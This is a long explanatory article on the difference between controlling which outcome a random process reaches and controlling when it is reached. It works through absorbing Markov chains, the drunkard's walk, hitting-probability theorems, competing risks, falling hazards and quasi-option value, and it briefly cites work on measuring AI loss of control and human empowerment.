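# Controlling which outcome occurs versus controlling when it occurs

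## What is the difference between controlling which outcome occurs and controlling when?

An agent can influence which ending a process reaches or how soon it ends. A juror's vote can turn an acquittal into a conviction, while a lawyer who wins an adjournment delays the verdict and may not change it. Probability theory uses separate calculations for where a random process ends and how long it takes. The distinction is less clear in other fields. Philosophers disagree about whether delaying an event is a way of causing it, and researchers who measure how much power people or machines have over their surroundings often use a single number that combines both kinds of influence.

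### The hold-or-release example

A simple invented process shows the difference. The process moves in steps and is either live or ended. At each step while it is live, an agent chooses to hold or to release. The process ends at that step with probability 0.1 if the agent holds and 0.5 if the agent releases. It never restarts after it ends.

The process is certain to end, whatever the agent does. Even if the agent holds at every step, the chance that the process is still live after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50, and it approaches zero as n grows. Releasing at any step only lowers the chance.

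The agent's choice does affect how long the process takes. If p is the chance of ending at each step and m is the mean number of steps until the end, then m = 1 + (1 − p)m, because one step always passes and, with probability 1 − p, the process continues with the same expected wait ahead. This gives m = 1/p. The average wait is 10 steps if the agent always holds and 2 if it always releases.

Two accounts of control suggest that this agent has none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to choose goals within plausible reach and then meet them reliably, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. A goal that is a foregone conclusion does not count. The paper's example is the sunrise, which nobody can claim to control because it happens whatever people do. The end of the hold-or-release process is just as settled.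 *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) describes a test from psychology in which a child picks one of two closed hands. The child has control if only one hand hides a candy, but not if both do, because then either choice yields a candy.

It is about as easy to say that an agent who can change only when an outcome occurs does have control. The agent can make the average wait five times as long, which is valuable if the end is painful or expensive. People also seem to feel control in such situations. Langlois and her co-authors told 63 students that they would proofread medical manuscripts for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on the contents of an envelope. Some students chose between two envelopes that they knew held different times. Others chose between envelopes that they knew held the same time, and the rest watched the experimenter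 flip a coin to pick the envelope. Nobody learned their own time before filling in a questionnaire. The students who chose between different times reported more control and more responsibility than the other two groups, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. Yet their choice could affect only how soon the proofreading would end, since every envelope required some.

The experiment only partly supports "yes". The students reported how much they had controlled *how long* they would proofread. If they had been asked whether they controlled whether they would proofread at all, most would presumably have said no. Langlois and colleagues define control as influence over which outcome is likely to occur, and the envelopes fit that definition because the possible outcomes were "2 minutes" and "20 minutes". In the candy case, the outcomes were "candy" and "no candy". The same definition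 covers both cases, but whether an agent that can only change the timing has control under it depends on which outcomes are listed.

### Three kinds of control

A *state* is a description of a process at one moment, complete enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) explains that fixing the policy in a decision problem produces a Markov chain with no decisions left to make. "Always hold" and "always release" are two policies, and they turn the example into two different chains.

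An *end state*, which mathematicians call an absorbing state, is one that the process never leaves after entering it. The *hitting time* of a state is the number of steps until the process first enters it. The *absorption probability* of an end state is the probability that the process finishes there, however long that takes. The LibreTexts textbook page *Absorbing Markov Chains* describes a man who wanders at random between the corners of a street, with his home at one end and a bar at the other. He stays at whichever he reaches first. Where he ends up and how long he takes are separate questions, each with its own matrix formula.

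*Control over the outcome* is the ability to change the probabilities of a process's possible end states. *Control over timing* is the ability to change how soon the process reaches one. *Timing-only control* is control over timing without control over the outcome, so every available policy gives the same end-state probabilities.

The standard test for control over which outcome occurs uses the probability of reaching a set of target states. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines this probability for a given policy, then takes its maximum and minimum over all policies. If the two differ, the choice of policy affects how likely the process is to reach the target states. In the hold-or-release example, both are 1, so the agent has no control over which outcome occurs. Its control is timing-only, since the mean wait ranges from 2 to 10 steps depending on the policy.

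Whether that agent delays or hastens the end of the process depends on what would happen without it. If the process would end on its own with probability 0.5 per step, the agent can only delay the end, so its control is *delay-only*. If that probability were 0.1, the agent could only hasten the end with the same two actions.

Suppose a committee is tied on a motion in a meeting that closes at five. The chair, who holds the casting vote, controls the outcome by deciding whether the motion passes, but has no say in when.

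Psychologists have measured control over timing in the workplace. *New measures of job control, cognitive demand, and production responsibility* (Jackson, Wall and colleagues, 1993) presents scales for shop-floor employees that measure timing control and method control separately. A similar *Job Control Questionnaire* asks workers whether they decide when to start and finish a piece of work. Other items ask whether they can control how much they produce and how good it is. A worker could report a great deal of control over timing and none over the product.

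If nobody is going to drink a carton of milk, its owner can control only when it turns sour. It will sour within a day or so on the counter, or after a week or more in the fridge. Other cases are mixed. A traveller who sets out for the station ten minutes late changes when she arrives, and may also change whether she catches her train.

### The outcome depends on its description

The sorting above works only once someone has specified the possible outcomes. *Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) gives an example in which this choice matters. Heavy rain falls on a forest in April. Electrical storms follow in May and June, and in June lightning starts a fire. Without the April rain, the forest would have burned in May. The rain made no difference if the possible outcomes are "the forest burns" and "the forest does not burn", but it determined the outcome if they are "the forest burns in May" and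 "the forest burns in June". Philosophers dispute whether the rain was therefore a cause of the fire, but the point about control does not depend on the answer. Someone whose only power was to make it rain in April would have had control over whether the forest burned in June, but not over whether it burned at all.

In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) asks how long an event must be delayed before it counts as a different event rather than a later version of the same one. He concludes that the question has no determinate answer, and he thinks people are within their rights to assume different answers at different times in everyday speech. But anyone who wants to measure control has to say beforehand whether the date is part of the outcome, because that choice can change the result from no control to a great deal.

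Calculations usually account for timing through a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that a measure covers. *Towards Responsible AI* distinguishes the probability of reaching the target within a set number of steps from the probability of ever reaching it. In the hold-or-release example, the probability that the process ends within 5 steps is 0.97 if the agent always releases and 0.41 if it always holds. Without a horizon, both probabilities are 1.

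This also weakens the "no" that seemed to follow from the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. "The process has ended by step 5" is a state of the world that an agent can aim at, and it is not a foregone conclusion. An agent that releases achieves it 97 times in 100, which is reliable by most standards. Even an agent that always holds achieves the opposite goal, a process still live after step 5, only 59 times in 100. So if we apply Chin and colleagues' definition to goals with a date in them, this agent has a decent claim to control over hastening the end, but a much weaker one over delaying it. The definition leaves the threshold for "reliably" to the context, so under a more forgiving standard the agent would have both kinds of control.

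### Putting a number on control

One family of measures counts control in bits of information. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on and off, and someone sets the switch up or down with equal probability. A person who cannot see the switch is as unsure about the lamp as about a fair coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Telling them the position of the switch removes all of it. The *mutual information* between two variables is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Between this switch and this lamp it is one bit, and it would be zero if the wire connecting them were cut.

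It also falls to zero if the wire is intact but the owner always leaves the switch up, because there is no uncertainty to remove. The owner can still work the lamp, and *channel capacity* measures that ability. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could produce, so for a working switch it is one bit whatever the owner's habits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) applies the idea to agents. An agent's *empowerment* is the channel capacity from its actions to what it can later sense. If every action has one definite result, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so two states give one bit and one state gives zero.

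An agent with timing-only control therefore gets a different score depending on when the score is measured. In the hold-or-release example, only one final state is possible, so the agent's actions carry zero bits of information about it. After five steps, however, whether the process is still live gives some evidence of whether the agent has been holding, so the same agent scores above zero.

Other measures use a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an event's weight for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, an event one step away has a weight of 0.9 and an event ten steps away has a weight of 0.35. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that an agent that discounts by 0.9 values its options exactly as if it did not discount but had a 0.1 chance of dying at every step. This chance is a *hazard*, the probability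 that an event happens now given that it has not happened yet. In the hold-or-release example, the agent's choice sets the hazard of the end state at 0.1 or 0.5.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that they intend as an objective for AI systems. They base it on a person's capability to attain a given goal, scored as the discounted probability of attaining it. Such a score combines how likely the person is to attain the goal and how soon in one number.

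The same kind of score can mislead when it is applied to an event that an agent wants to avoid, where a lower number means better protection. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. For the agent that always holds, the score v satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9v), which gives 9/19, or about 0.47. A second agent fails at the first step with probability 10/19, or about 0.53, and otherwise prevents the event for good. Its score is 0.9 × 10/19, which is also 9/19. The two agents get the same score even though the second averts the event in nearly half of all cases and the first never does.

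Without a discount, the score matches the probability of success but ignores when success occurs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that where a task stops as soon as it succeeds or fails, a discounted objective may favour earlier success even when the probability of success is unchanged, and that a discount factor of 1 makes the objective match the probability exactly. With this setting, the agent that always holds scores 1 and the agent that prevents the event in nearly half of cases scores 0.53, as they should. But an agent that always releases also scores 1, so the score no longer distinguishes waiting 10 steps from waiting 2.

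## How do absorption probabilities and hitting times separate the two?

The hold-or-release process has only one end state. Most processes can finish in several places, so we have to calculate how likely each ending is and how long the process takes to reach one. For a process with finitely many states, *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) derives both answers from one table of probabilities. Its formulas also explain why an agent can change every waiting time without changing the probability of any ending.

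### The matrices of an absorbing chain

A Markov chain is *absorbing* if it has at least one end state and can reach an end state from every other state, perhaps after several steps. The other states are *transient*. The chain's one-step probabilities form a matrix with a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state. Listing the transient states before the end states puts this matrix into its *canonical form*, which has four blocks. The block Q holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state into an end state. The other two blocks contain only zeros and ones, because a process in an end state stays there.

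The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities of being in each transient state after n steps, given the starting state. They shrink towards zero as n grows. Because the process can reach an end state from every transient state, there is some number of steps m within which it has at least a probability p > 0 of ending, wherever it starts. The probability that it is still going after km steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so an absorbing chain ends with probability 1.

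The entry in row i and column j of the *fundamental matrix*, N, is the average number of steps the process spends in transient state j if it starts in i, counting the starting step. The chance of being in j after k steps is an entry of Qᵏ, and adding these chances over all k gives this average. So N = I + Q + Q² + …, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the sum by I − Q cancels every term except I, which gives N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

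The expected times to absorption are t = N1, where 1 is a column of ones. Each entry of t is the sum of a row of N, because the time before absorption is the total time the process spends in transient states.

The absorption probabilities are B = NR. The process finishes in a given end state by stepping into it from a transient state, and an entry of R gives the chance of that step on each visit. Multiplying this chance by the average number of visits to the transient state, then adding over all transient states, gives the probability of finishing in that end state. Kemeny and Snell also derive the formula by looking one step ahead. The process either enters the end state at once or moves to a transient state and continues from there, so B = R + QB, and solving for B gives NR.

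In the hold-or-release example, each matrix is a single number. If the agent always holds, Q is 0.9 and R is 0.1, so N = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the average wait found earlier. The absorption probability is NR = 10 × 0.1 = 1.

### The drunkard's walk

Grinstead and Snell's textbook, which LibreTexts hosts, applies these formulas to the man who wanders between his home and a bar. The street has five corners, numbered 0 to 4, with his home at 0 and the bar at 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3, he is equally likely to walk one block left or right. In the table of his moves, the columns for corners 1 to 3 make up Q, and the columns for corners 0 and 4 make up R.

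| Corner now | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To home | To bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The inverse of I − Q gives the average number of steps he spends at each corner. Its row sums are the expected times until he reaches an ending, and multiplying it by R gives the probability of each ending.

| Starting corner | Steps at 1 | Steps at 2 | Steps at 3 | Expected time | Ends at home | Ends at bar |
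|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The top row shows that a man who starts at corner 1 spends an average of 1.5 steps there, 1 step at corner 2 and 1/2 step at corner 3, for a total of 3. He can get home only from corner 1, where half of his moves take him home, so he ends at home with probability 1.5 × 1/2 = 3/4. He can reach the bar only from corner 3, where half of his moves take him there, so he ends at the bar with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

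On a street of n blocks, a man who starts x blocks from home reaches the bar before home with probability x/n, and his walk lasts x(n − x) steps on average. The length of the walk varies a good deal. On a four-block street, the average is 3 or 4 steps, depending on the starting corner. Kemeny and Snell's formula gives a variance of 8 from each of the three corners, so the standard deviation is about 2.8 steps.

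Kemeny and Snell also work out a version in which the walker goes right with probability 2/3. With the bar again on the right, a man who starts in the middle ends at the bar with probability 4/5 instead of 1/2, while the expected time falls only from 4 steps to 3.6. Someone who could bias the walker's choices in this way would have much more control over where he ends up than over when he gets there.

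### Slowing the walk

Now suppose an agent can hold the walker back but can't steer him. On each step from corner i, he moves with probability aᵢ and otherwise stays where he is. When he does move, he goes left or right with the same probabilities as before. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries aᵢ.

The new chain has Q′ = (I − D) + DQ, because the walker either stays put or makes one of his old moves, and R′ = DR. If every aᵢ is above zero, three lines give the result:

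I − Q′ = D − DQ = D(I − Q)

N′ = (I − Q′)⁻¹ = (I − Q)⁻¹D⁻¹ = ND⁻¹

B′ = N′R′ = ND⁻¹DR = NR = B, but t′ = N′1 = ND⁻¹1

Slowing the walker at corner j multiplies his chance of leaving at any one step by aⱼ, so each visit there lasts 1/aⱼ steps on average. These effects cancel exactly in the probability of each ending, so those probabilities don't change, but the longer visits increase the expected time.

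If every aᵢ is 1/2, the expected times from corners 1, 2 and 3 double to 6, 8 and 6 steps, but a man who starts at corner 1 still ends at home with probability 3/4. The standard deviation of the time from the middle corner also rises, from 2.8 steps to 6.3.

Holding the walker back at only one corner doesn't change his chances of ending up at home or at the bar either. Suppose the agent leaves corners 2 and 3 alone but lets him leave corner 1 only one step in ten. The expected times from corners 1, 2 and 3 become 16.5, 13 and 7.5 steps. Detaining him one block from home doesn't make him less likely to get there, because he can't go to the bar while he is standing at corner 1, and when he finally moves he still has an even chance of going home.

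An agent that adjusts the numbers aᵢ as it watches the walk has no more control over the ending than one that fixes them in advance. If we delete the waits from a record of the walk, we are left with a list of corners, and at each one the walker went left or right with equal probability. Longer or shorter waits don't change the probability of any such list. However, the agent must choose each delay before it knows which way the walker is about to turn. If it could hold him only when he was heading for the bar, it would influence where he ends up.

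Every aᵢ must also be above zero. If one is zero, D has no inverse and the second line of the proof fails. A walker who gets to that corner never leaves it, so he reaches neither home nor the bar.

The hold-or-release example is the simplest case of slowing. Always holding is the same as always releasing with a = 1/5, because 0.1 is a fifth of 0.5.

The argument also works in reverse, by removing waits from a process that has them. Kemeny and Snell do this with a college where each year a student flunks out with probability 0.2, repeats the year with probability 0.1 and moves up with probability 0.7. They set the chance of repeating to zero and scale up the others to 0.22 and 0.78. This reduces a first-year student's average stay from 3.17 years to 2.85, which is the average number of different year groups the student passes through, but leaves the probability of graduating at 0.37.

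A process can also run in continuous time, waiting a random time in each state before it jumps. The lecture notes *Class structure and hitting times* point out that the probability of ever reaching a state then depends only on where the process jumps, not on how long it waits. In their example, the process waits half a unit of time on average in state 1 and then jumps to state 2. There it waits a third of a unit on average before returning to state 1 with probability 1/3 or entering the end state with probability 2/3. The expected time from state 1 to the end state is 5/4. Doubling the average wait in state 2 raises this time to 7/4, but the chance of returning from state 2 to state 1 before the process ends is still 1/3.

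### When do two processes differ only in their clocks?

Slowing a process does not change its hitting probabilities, the chances that it ever reaches each state or set of states. The converse question is whether two processes with the same hitting probabilities must differ only in speed.

Blumenthal, Getoor and McKean (1962), in *Markov Processes with Identical Hitting Distributions*, gave general conditions under which the answer is yes. The *hitting distribution* of a set describes where in the set a process first arrives, along with the chance that it arrives at all. Their theorem concerns two Markov processes whose probabilities don't depend on the date and which satisfy some standard regularity conditions. It has two main hypotheses:

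- From every starting point, the two processes have the same hitting distribution for every compact set (roughly, every closed and bounded region).
- A growing sequence of compact sets fills the whole space, and the process is certain to leave each of them eventually.

Under these hypotheses, running one process on a suitable continuous random clock, whose speed can depend on the path the process takes, gives it the same transition probabilities as the other. The hypothesis about leaving compact sets is usually unnecessary. Blumenthal and colleagues give a common continuity condition under which the hypothesis about hitting distributions is enough on its own.

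Walsh (1984), in *On the Chacon-Jamison Theorem*, compares such a clock to a projector that runs at an erratic speed. An observer watching a film of a process sees the right places in the right order, but at the wrong times. The observer can work out the projector's speed from a single showing if the process never pauses, but not if it rests in some states for random lengths of time, because a long pause on the screen could come from the process or from the projector. Similarly, in the hold-or-release example, one long run might be the result of holding or of luck.

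Walsh derives the 1962 theorem from this idea. He first adjusts the clock in each state where the processes pause by the ratio of their rates of leaving it. The numbers aᵢ serve the same purpose in the drunkard's walk. He also shows that the slowed process need not be Markov, as long as its hitting distributions depend only on its current state. This covers many agents that choose how long to delay based on what has happened so far.

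Csink and Øksendal obtain a version of the theorem for diffusions, which are processes that move continuously and at random, like a speck of dust in water. *On diffusions with discontinuous scales* (2022) considers a process on a line that, starting from x, reaches point a before point b with probability (b − x)/(b − a). Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, has the same probabilities, so by the theorem the process must be Brownian motion on a different clock. If a is 0, b is 4 and x is 1, the formula gives 3/4, which is the drunkard's chance of getting home from corner 1.

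Two decades later, Glover (1983), in *Markov processes with identical hitting probabilities*, showed that a weaker condition is enough for many processes. We need to know only the probability that each process ever enters a set, not where it enters. Glover assumes that both processes are transient, meaning roughly that they eventually leave every bounded region for good, and adds a technical condition called absolute continuity. Some assumption of this kind is needed because a process that is certain to visit every region has a hitting probability of 1 for all of them, so we can't learn how it moves from those probabilities.

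*Condenser Potentials* (Glover and Rao, 1996) shows more generally that a process's *potential theory* can be recovered from its hitting probabilities. For a finite chain, as *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain* (Foti, 2013) explains, the corresponding object is the fundamental matrix, and here the converse has a short proof. Let hᵢⱼ be the probability that a process starting in transient state i is ever in transient state j. The process has to reach j before it can spend any time there, and it then spends nⱼⱼ steps there on average, so nᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼnⱼⱼ. If two chains have the same hitting probabilities, each column of N′ is therefore a multiple of the same column of N. So N′ = ND⁻¹ for some diagonal matrix D, and I − Q′ = D(I − Q), as in the slowed walk. If the chains also have the same absorption probabilities, then R′ = (I − Q′)B = D(I − Q)B = DR, so the chains differ only in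 their speed at each state.

This proof uses the probability of passing through each transient state as well as the probability of reaching each end state. Two processes can have the same end-state probabilities but take quite different routes, so an agent that controls only timing may be able to change the route as well as the speed.

### A test for agents that choose their actions

In a LibreTexts exercise, Smith is in jail with 3 dollars and needs 8 for bail. A guard agrees to a series of bets, each of which Smith wins with probability 0.4, gaining or losing his stake. He can play timidly, betting one dollar each time, or boldly, betting as much as he can without a win taking him past 8 dollars. Larger bets settle the game sooner, but here they also change his chance of making bail. The formulas above give the results for the guard's game and for a fair version of it.

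| Chance of winning each bet | Play | Chance of reaching 8 dollars | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Timid | 0.10 | 11.1 |
| 0.4 | Bold | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | Timid | 0.375 | 15 |
| 0.5 | Bold | 0.375 | 1.75 |

The size of Smith's stakes affects how long he plays in both games, but it affects his chance of getting out only in the guard's game. In the fair game, the stakes also affect which amounts he holds along the way. He has 4 dollars at some point with probability 3/4 if he plays timidly, but only 1/4 if he plays boldly. His control in the fair game is still timing-only with respect to the final outcome, because his choice of route doesn't change his chance of getting out.

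When a process has several end states, the test used for the hold-or-release agent has to compare the highest and lowest probability that any policy gives each one. If the two are equal for every end state, all policies give the same probabilities, so the agent has no control over the outcome. It has some control if they differ for even one end state. An agent with no control over the outcome has timing-only control if its policies differ in how long the process takes, and otherwise controls neither the outcome nor the timing.

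There are infinitely many policies, because an agent can base its choices on everything that has happened so far. But they don't all need to be tried. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites a classical result that a policy that always takes the same action in the same state can be the best one for reaching a target. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, but the paper also notes that the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the target can be found in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as states are added.

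If the process is certain to end under every policy, there is an even simpler check. We can choose any one policy and let f(i) be the probability, under that policy, of finishing in a given end state from state i. An action is fair in a given state if the average value of f after one step equals its current value. Another LibreTexts exercise describes a fair game as one in which a player's expected fortune is the same after a step as before it, and shows that on a finite set of states such a game stays fair to the end. So if every action in every state is fair, no combination of actions can change the expected final value of f. That value is the probability of finishing in the chosen end state, because f ends at 1 there and at 0 in the others.

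If an action fails the check in some state, the agent can change the probability of the ending from that state by taking the action once and then returning to the original policy. So the one-step check detects control over the outcome whenever there is any.

Smith's fair game passes because his chance of reaching 8 dollars is his fortune divided by 8, and a fair bet of any size leaves his average fortune unchanged. Slowing the drunkard also passes, because he either stays where he is, with the same chance of each ending, or makes one of his usual moves, which are already fair. Biasing his steps fails. From corner 2 his chance of ending at the bar is 1/2, but one move with a 2/3 chance of going right raises his average chance to 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 7/12.

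The check can fail if the agent can keep the process going for ever. An action that holds the walker at corner 1 with certainty leaves f unchanged, so it counts as fair. But by repeating it for ever, the agent can reduce the walker's chance of getting home from there to zero. The highest and lowest probabilities then differ, even though every action has passed the check. *Of Cores* (2019) describes an *end component* as a set of states that some policy can keep the process inside for ever. Corner 1 is an end component with one state.

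End components also cause problems for the usual way of calculating the two extremes, which starts with a guess and repeatedly updates it by looking one step ahead. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes that without end components, this procedure converges to the right answer from any starting guess. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives a four-state example with an end component. From one state, the highest probability of reaching the target is 1 and the lowest is 0.5, because the agent can keep the process moving between two other states without ever reaching the target. The standard remedy when calculating the lowest probability is to merge every end component outside the target into one extra end state, which represents never reaching the target.

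## When does the power to delay become power over the outcome?

An agent that can only delay a process may still change how it ends. Something else may happen in the meantime, or each delay may make the next one more effective. People may learn something while they wait, or concede to avoid waiting. None of this can happen in the hold-or-release example, but small changes to the example would give the agent control over the outcome.

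### A rival ending

Suppose a process can end in A or B. Whitt (2014), in *Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, models such a process as a race between clocks. Each ending has its own clock, which goes off after a random time, and the first clock to go off determines how the process ends. A's clock has a constant rate a, which means the chance that it goes off in a very short time h is about ah. B's clock has rate b and runs independently of A's.

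While the process is running, its chance of ending in A at any moment is proportional to a, and its chance of ending at all is proportional to a + b. So it ends in A with probability a/(a + b), and the average wait is 1/(a + b).

| Change | Rate of A | Rate of B | Chance of A | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halve A's rate | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Halve both rates | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
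| Lower A's rate by a third and raise B's by a third | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The chance of each ending depends only on the ratio of the rates, while the average wait depends only on their sum. Halving both rates doubles the average wait without changing the chances, so it is the same kind of slowing as holding back the drunkard. Halving only A's rate changes both the chances and the average wait. In the last row, the chances change but the average wait stays the same.

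Whitt also shows that which clock goes off first is independent of when that happens, so a run that happens to be long is no more likely to end in B than a short one. But an agent that makes runs longer by slowing A does make B more likely. Someone who studied only runs without interference would find no connection between their length and their outcome, and might wrongly conclude that delaying A could not affect the outcome.

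Even a temporary delay can give the agent power over which outcome occurs. Suppose the agent can stop A's clock for a time T while B's keeps running. A can then win only if B's clock has not gone off by time T, which has probability e^(−bT), so A's chance of winning falls to e^(−bT) × a/(a + b). If both rates are 1, stopping A's clock for one unit of time reduces that chance from 0.50 to 0.18. If B's rate is only 0.01, the same delay reduces it from 0.99 to 0.98. The agent's power over the outcome therefore depends on how likely B's clock is to go off during the delay.

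Suppose the hold-or-release example also has a rival outcome, in which someone repairs the fault behind the process and stops it for good, with a 0.05 chance of this at every live step. The original ending now has probability 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, if the agent always holds, and 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, if it always releases. The agent has the same two actions as before, but its control is no longer limited to timing.

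The chance of a rival outcome occurring can change over time. For example, a train leaves at a set time, so a traveller with half an hour to spare still catches it after a 20-minute delay but misses it after a 40-minute one. Medical statisticians call rival outcomes competing risks, and they must account for rates that change as patients age.

### Delay that keeps improving

Even when a process can end in only one way, an agent may be able to postpone that ending forever. Hellman explains in *Nuclear War* why this is hard. He compares nuclear deterrence to playing Russian roulette every day. Adding chambers to the revolver only delays the player's death, just as holding only delays the end of the hold-or-release process. Hellman thinks nuclear war is likewise inevitable as long as each day carries some risk of it, and that halving the number of weapons would not change this.

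The argument is sound for roulette because the hazard is the same every day, but it can fail if the hazard keeps falling. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the hazards at successive steps, all below 1. The probability that the event never happens is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

To see why, suppose first that the sum grows without limit. Each factor 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the product of the first n factors is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazards. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows. Now suppose the sum is finite. After some step, the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. The chance that the event occurs in any of those later steps is no more than their total hazard, so a process that gets that far has more than an even chance of never having the event occur. The process has some chance of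 getting that far because only finitely many steps come before and none has a hazard of 1.

Sahoo (2021), in *Infinite products and their applications to infinite series*, works out a case in which the sum of the hazards is finite. Let the hazard at step k be 1/k², starting from k = 2. If the event has not happened before step k, the probability that it does not happen at that step is 1 − 1/k², or (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². Most of the terms cancel in the product of these factors, so the probability that the event has not happened by step n is (n + 1)/(2n). This is 0.55 at step 10 and approaches 1/2. So an agent that can lower the hazard on this schedule prevents the event half the time just by postponing it.

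Even if the hazard approaches zero, an agent can have enormous control over when an event happens without any control over whether it happens. *Infinite Products*, an online text on the subject, gives the example of a hazard of 1/k, where the probability that the event has not happened by step n is 1/n. This probability falls to zero, so the event is certain to happen eventually. Yet its average waiting time is infinite, because adding up these probabilities over all steps gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

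In the hold-or-release example, suppose the agent gets better at holding, so that the hazard starts at 0.1 and falls by a fifth with every step. The hazards then add up to 0.5, and the probability that the process never ends is 0.60. With a constant hazard of 0.1, that probability was zero.

The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a calculation of this kind by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that war ever happens is 5%. The article also reports the argument that nuclear weapons should be abolished because even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. The yearly risk would never reach zero, but if it started at 1%, the chance of war ever happening would be only about 2%.

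The article objects to comparisons with coin tosses because one year's events affect the next year's risk. It argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. This is a good objection to assuming a constant hazard, but not to multiplying the factors, since each hazard is already the probability of the event given that it has not happened yet. It is still unknown whether the hazards have a finite sum. Records of past years cannot settle this, because the answer depends on the hazard in the indefinite future.

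### Deadlines, new options and new information

Waiting can also affect the outcome because the world changes in the meantime. The simplest case is a deadline. Suppose somebody will cancel the hold-or-release process if it is still live after five steps. The probability of cancellation is 0.59 if the agent always holds and 0.03 if it always releases.

A new option has a similar effect. If a way to stop the process for good becomes available after step 10, an agent that always holds has a 35% chance of keeping the process live long enough for someone to use it, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for an agent that always releases.

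Economists have studied most closely the case in which people learn while they wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural land, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The benefit they identified is now called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, a decision that is hard to undo, and a chance to learn more before making it.

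Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a two-period version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose an owner can build on a piece of land now, or wait one period and then decide. The building can't be undone. Building now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, a developed site turns out to be worth either 60 or −40, with equal probability, and undeveloped land is worth zero.

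| | Build now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait and learn the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period benefit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected second-period benefit | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that the owner ever builds | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the owner can't learn anything by waiting, they only lose the first 10. The site is still worth 10 on average, so they build one period later, and the delay changes only when they build. If the owner learns the value first, they build when it is 60 and leave the land alone when it is −40, for an average of 30. Waiting is then the best choice, and it halves the chance that the owner ever builds. The quasi-option value is 20, which is the 30 from waiting with the information minus the 10 from waiting without it.

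Fisher and Hanemann stress that quasi-option value has to be weighed against the cost of waiting, so the owner should sometimes build at once. If building now earned 25 in the first period instead of 10, its total would be 35, and the owner should not wait, even though better information will arrive later.

Economists who study business investment reach the same result by treating a firm's chance to invest as an option that it can use now or keep for later. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) shows that the two formulations are mathematically equivalent, and points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting.

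Sometimes a decision-maker learns nothing by waiting, because the information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. The prospect of learning is then a reason to drill at least some wells early. Fisher and Hanemann think this is less common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage, since biologists can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down.

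The argument is also less general when the choice is how much to build rather than whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for those in another.

In all these models, the person who waits also decides the outcome. An agent who can only delay is in a weaker position, because waiting for information gives them power over the outcome only if the information changes the mind of someone who already has that power. Suppose a campaigner can hold up the building work for one period but can't stop it, and the news arrives during that period. If the owner would bear the loss of 40, bad news makes the owner give up, so the campaigner has cut the chance of building from 1 to 1/2. But if the neighbours would bear the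 loss and the owner would profit either way, the owner builds whatever the news is, and the campaigner has only delayed the work.

### Bargaining over delay

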